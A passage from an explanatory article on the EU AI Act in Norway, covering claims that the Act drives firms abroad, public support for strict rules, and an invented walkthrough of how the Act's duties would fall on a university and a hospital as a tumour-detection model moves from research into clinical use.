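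There is little evidence that the Act itself drives companies out. Computer Weekly named four companies that had moved or were moving. Gelato and the robotics firm 1X blamed Norwegian taxes. Cognite wanted faster growth than Europe's regulated market allowed, and Consigli wanted a more open business culture. None is reported to have left because of the AI Act. Von Krogh's account is more direct, but it is second-hand and does not separate regulation from access to capital. Bram Timmermans of the Norwegian School of Economics expected the Act to make little difference, because Norway has few companies that develop fundamental technology. Most of its AI firms build applications for industries such as oil, fish farming and shipping.

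Support for tough AI rules crossed party lines. The right-wing Progress Party, which fought the 2025 election against the Labour government largely over taxes, also backed them. In a survey by the consultancy Ramboll, about 70 per cent of Norwegians wanted strict rules.

### An illustration: from research model to hospital tool

The research exemption, the high-risk rules and the Norwegian delay all affect medical AI. In this invented example, a Norwegian university trains a model to find tumours on chest scans and later supplies it to a hospital. When the hospital starts using the model, the high-risk rules for medical devices are in force in the EU. The table shows how EU law applies.

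| Stage | Date | What begins under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The university trains the model on archived scans for a paper | 2027 | Nothing, because of the research exemption |
| It improves the model in the laboratory for clinical use | Early 2028 | Nothing, because the model is not yet on the market or in service |
| Radiologists test the model on patients | Spring 2028 | The exemption no longer covers the testing |
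| The university supplies the model to the hospital under its own name | October 2028 | Provider duties for the university and user duties for the hospital |
| The hospital changes the model substantially or gives it a new purpose | 2030 | Provider duties for the hospital |

Data protection law, research ethics rules and, from the trial on patients, medical-device law apply as well.

The biggest change comes in October 2028, by which time the university must meet the high-risk requirements, including having a risk management system. The model must pass a conformity assessment and carry a CE mark before the hospital uses it. The university must then monitor the model's performance and report serious incidents. By October 2028, the Commission may have trimmed some of these requirements where medical-device law already covers them.

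The hospital's duties are lighter. It must follow the university's instructions, have competent people oversee the model, watch for problems and keep the logs. If the hospital later retrains the model on its own patients' data, or starts using it to decide who can safely wait for an appointment, it may have to take on the provider's duties as well.

The exemption only postpones the paperwork. A doctoral student in 2027 has no duty under the Act to record where each scan came from or how many of the patients were women. In 2028 the university will need that information, and if nobody kept it, the cheapest solution may be to train the model again. A research group that thinks its model could end up in a hospital should therefore keep records as if the Act already applied. *KI-forordningen kort fortalt* (Tranvik, Gaustad and colleagues, 2026) explains what the Act means for Norwegian higher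 education and research.

A model supplied in June 2028 would at first be exempt from the high-risk rules because it would already be on the market when they took effect. That gives developers a reason to hurry, which is undesirable in medicine. A hospital that built the model purely for its own use might also avoid the high-risk rules, because medical-device law is more lenient towards in-house devices and may not require the outside assessment on which high-risk status depends.

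The AI Act's duties do not apply in Norway until KI-loven is in force. If the Storting passes it in 2027 with the EU's dates, a hospital in Bergen will face the same requirements in October 2028 as one in Gothenburg. If the law is delayed beyond autumn 2028, the university could supply the model to the Bergen hospital under medical-device and data protection law alone, but would have to meet the AI Act's full requirements before the Gothenburg hospital could use it.
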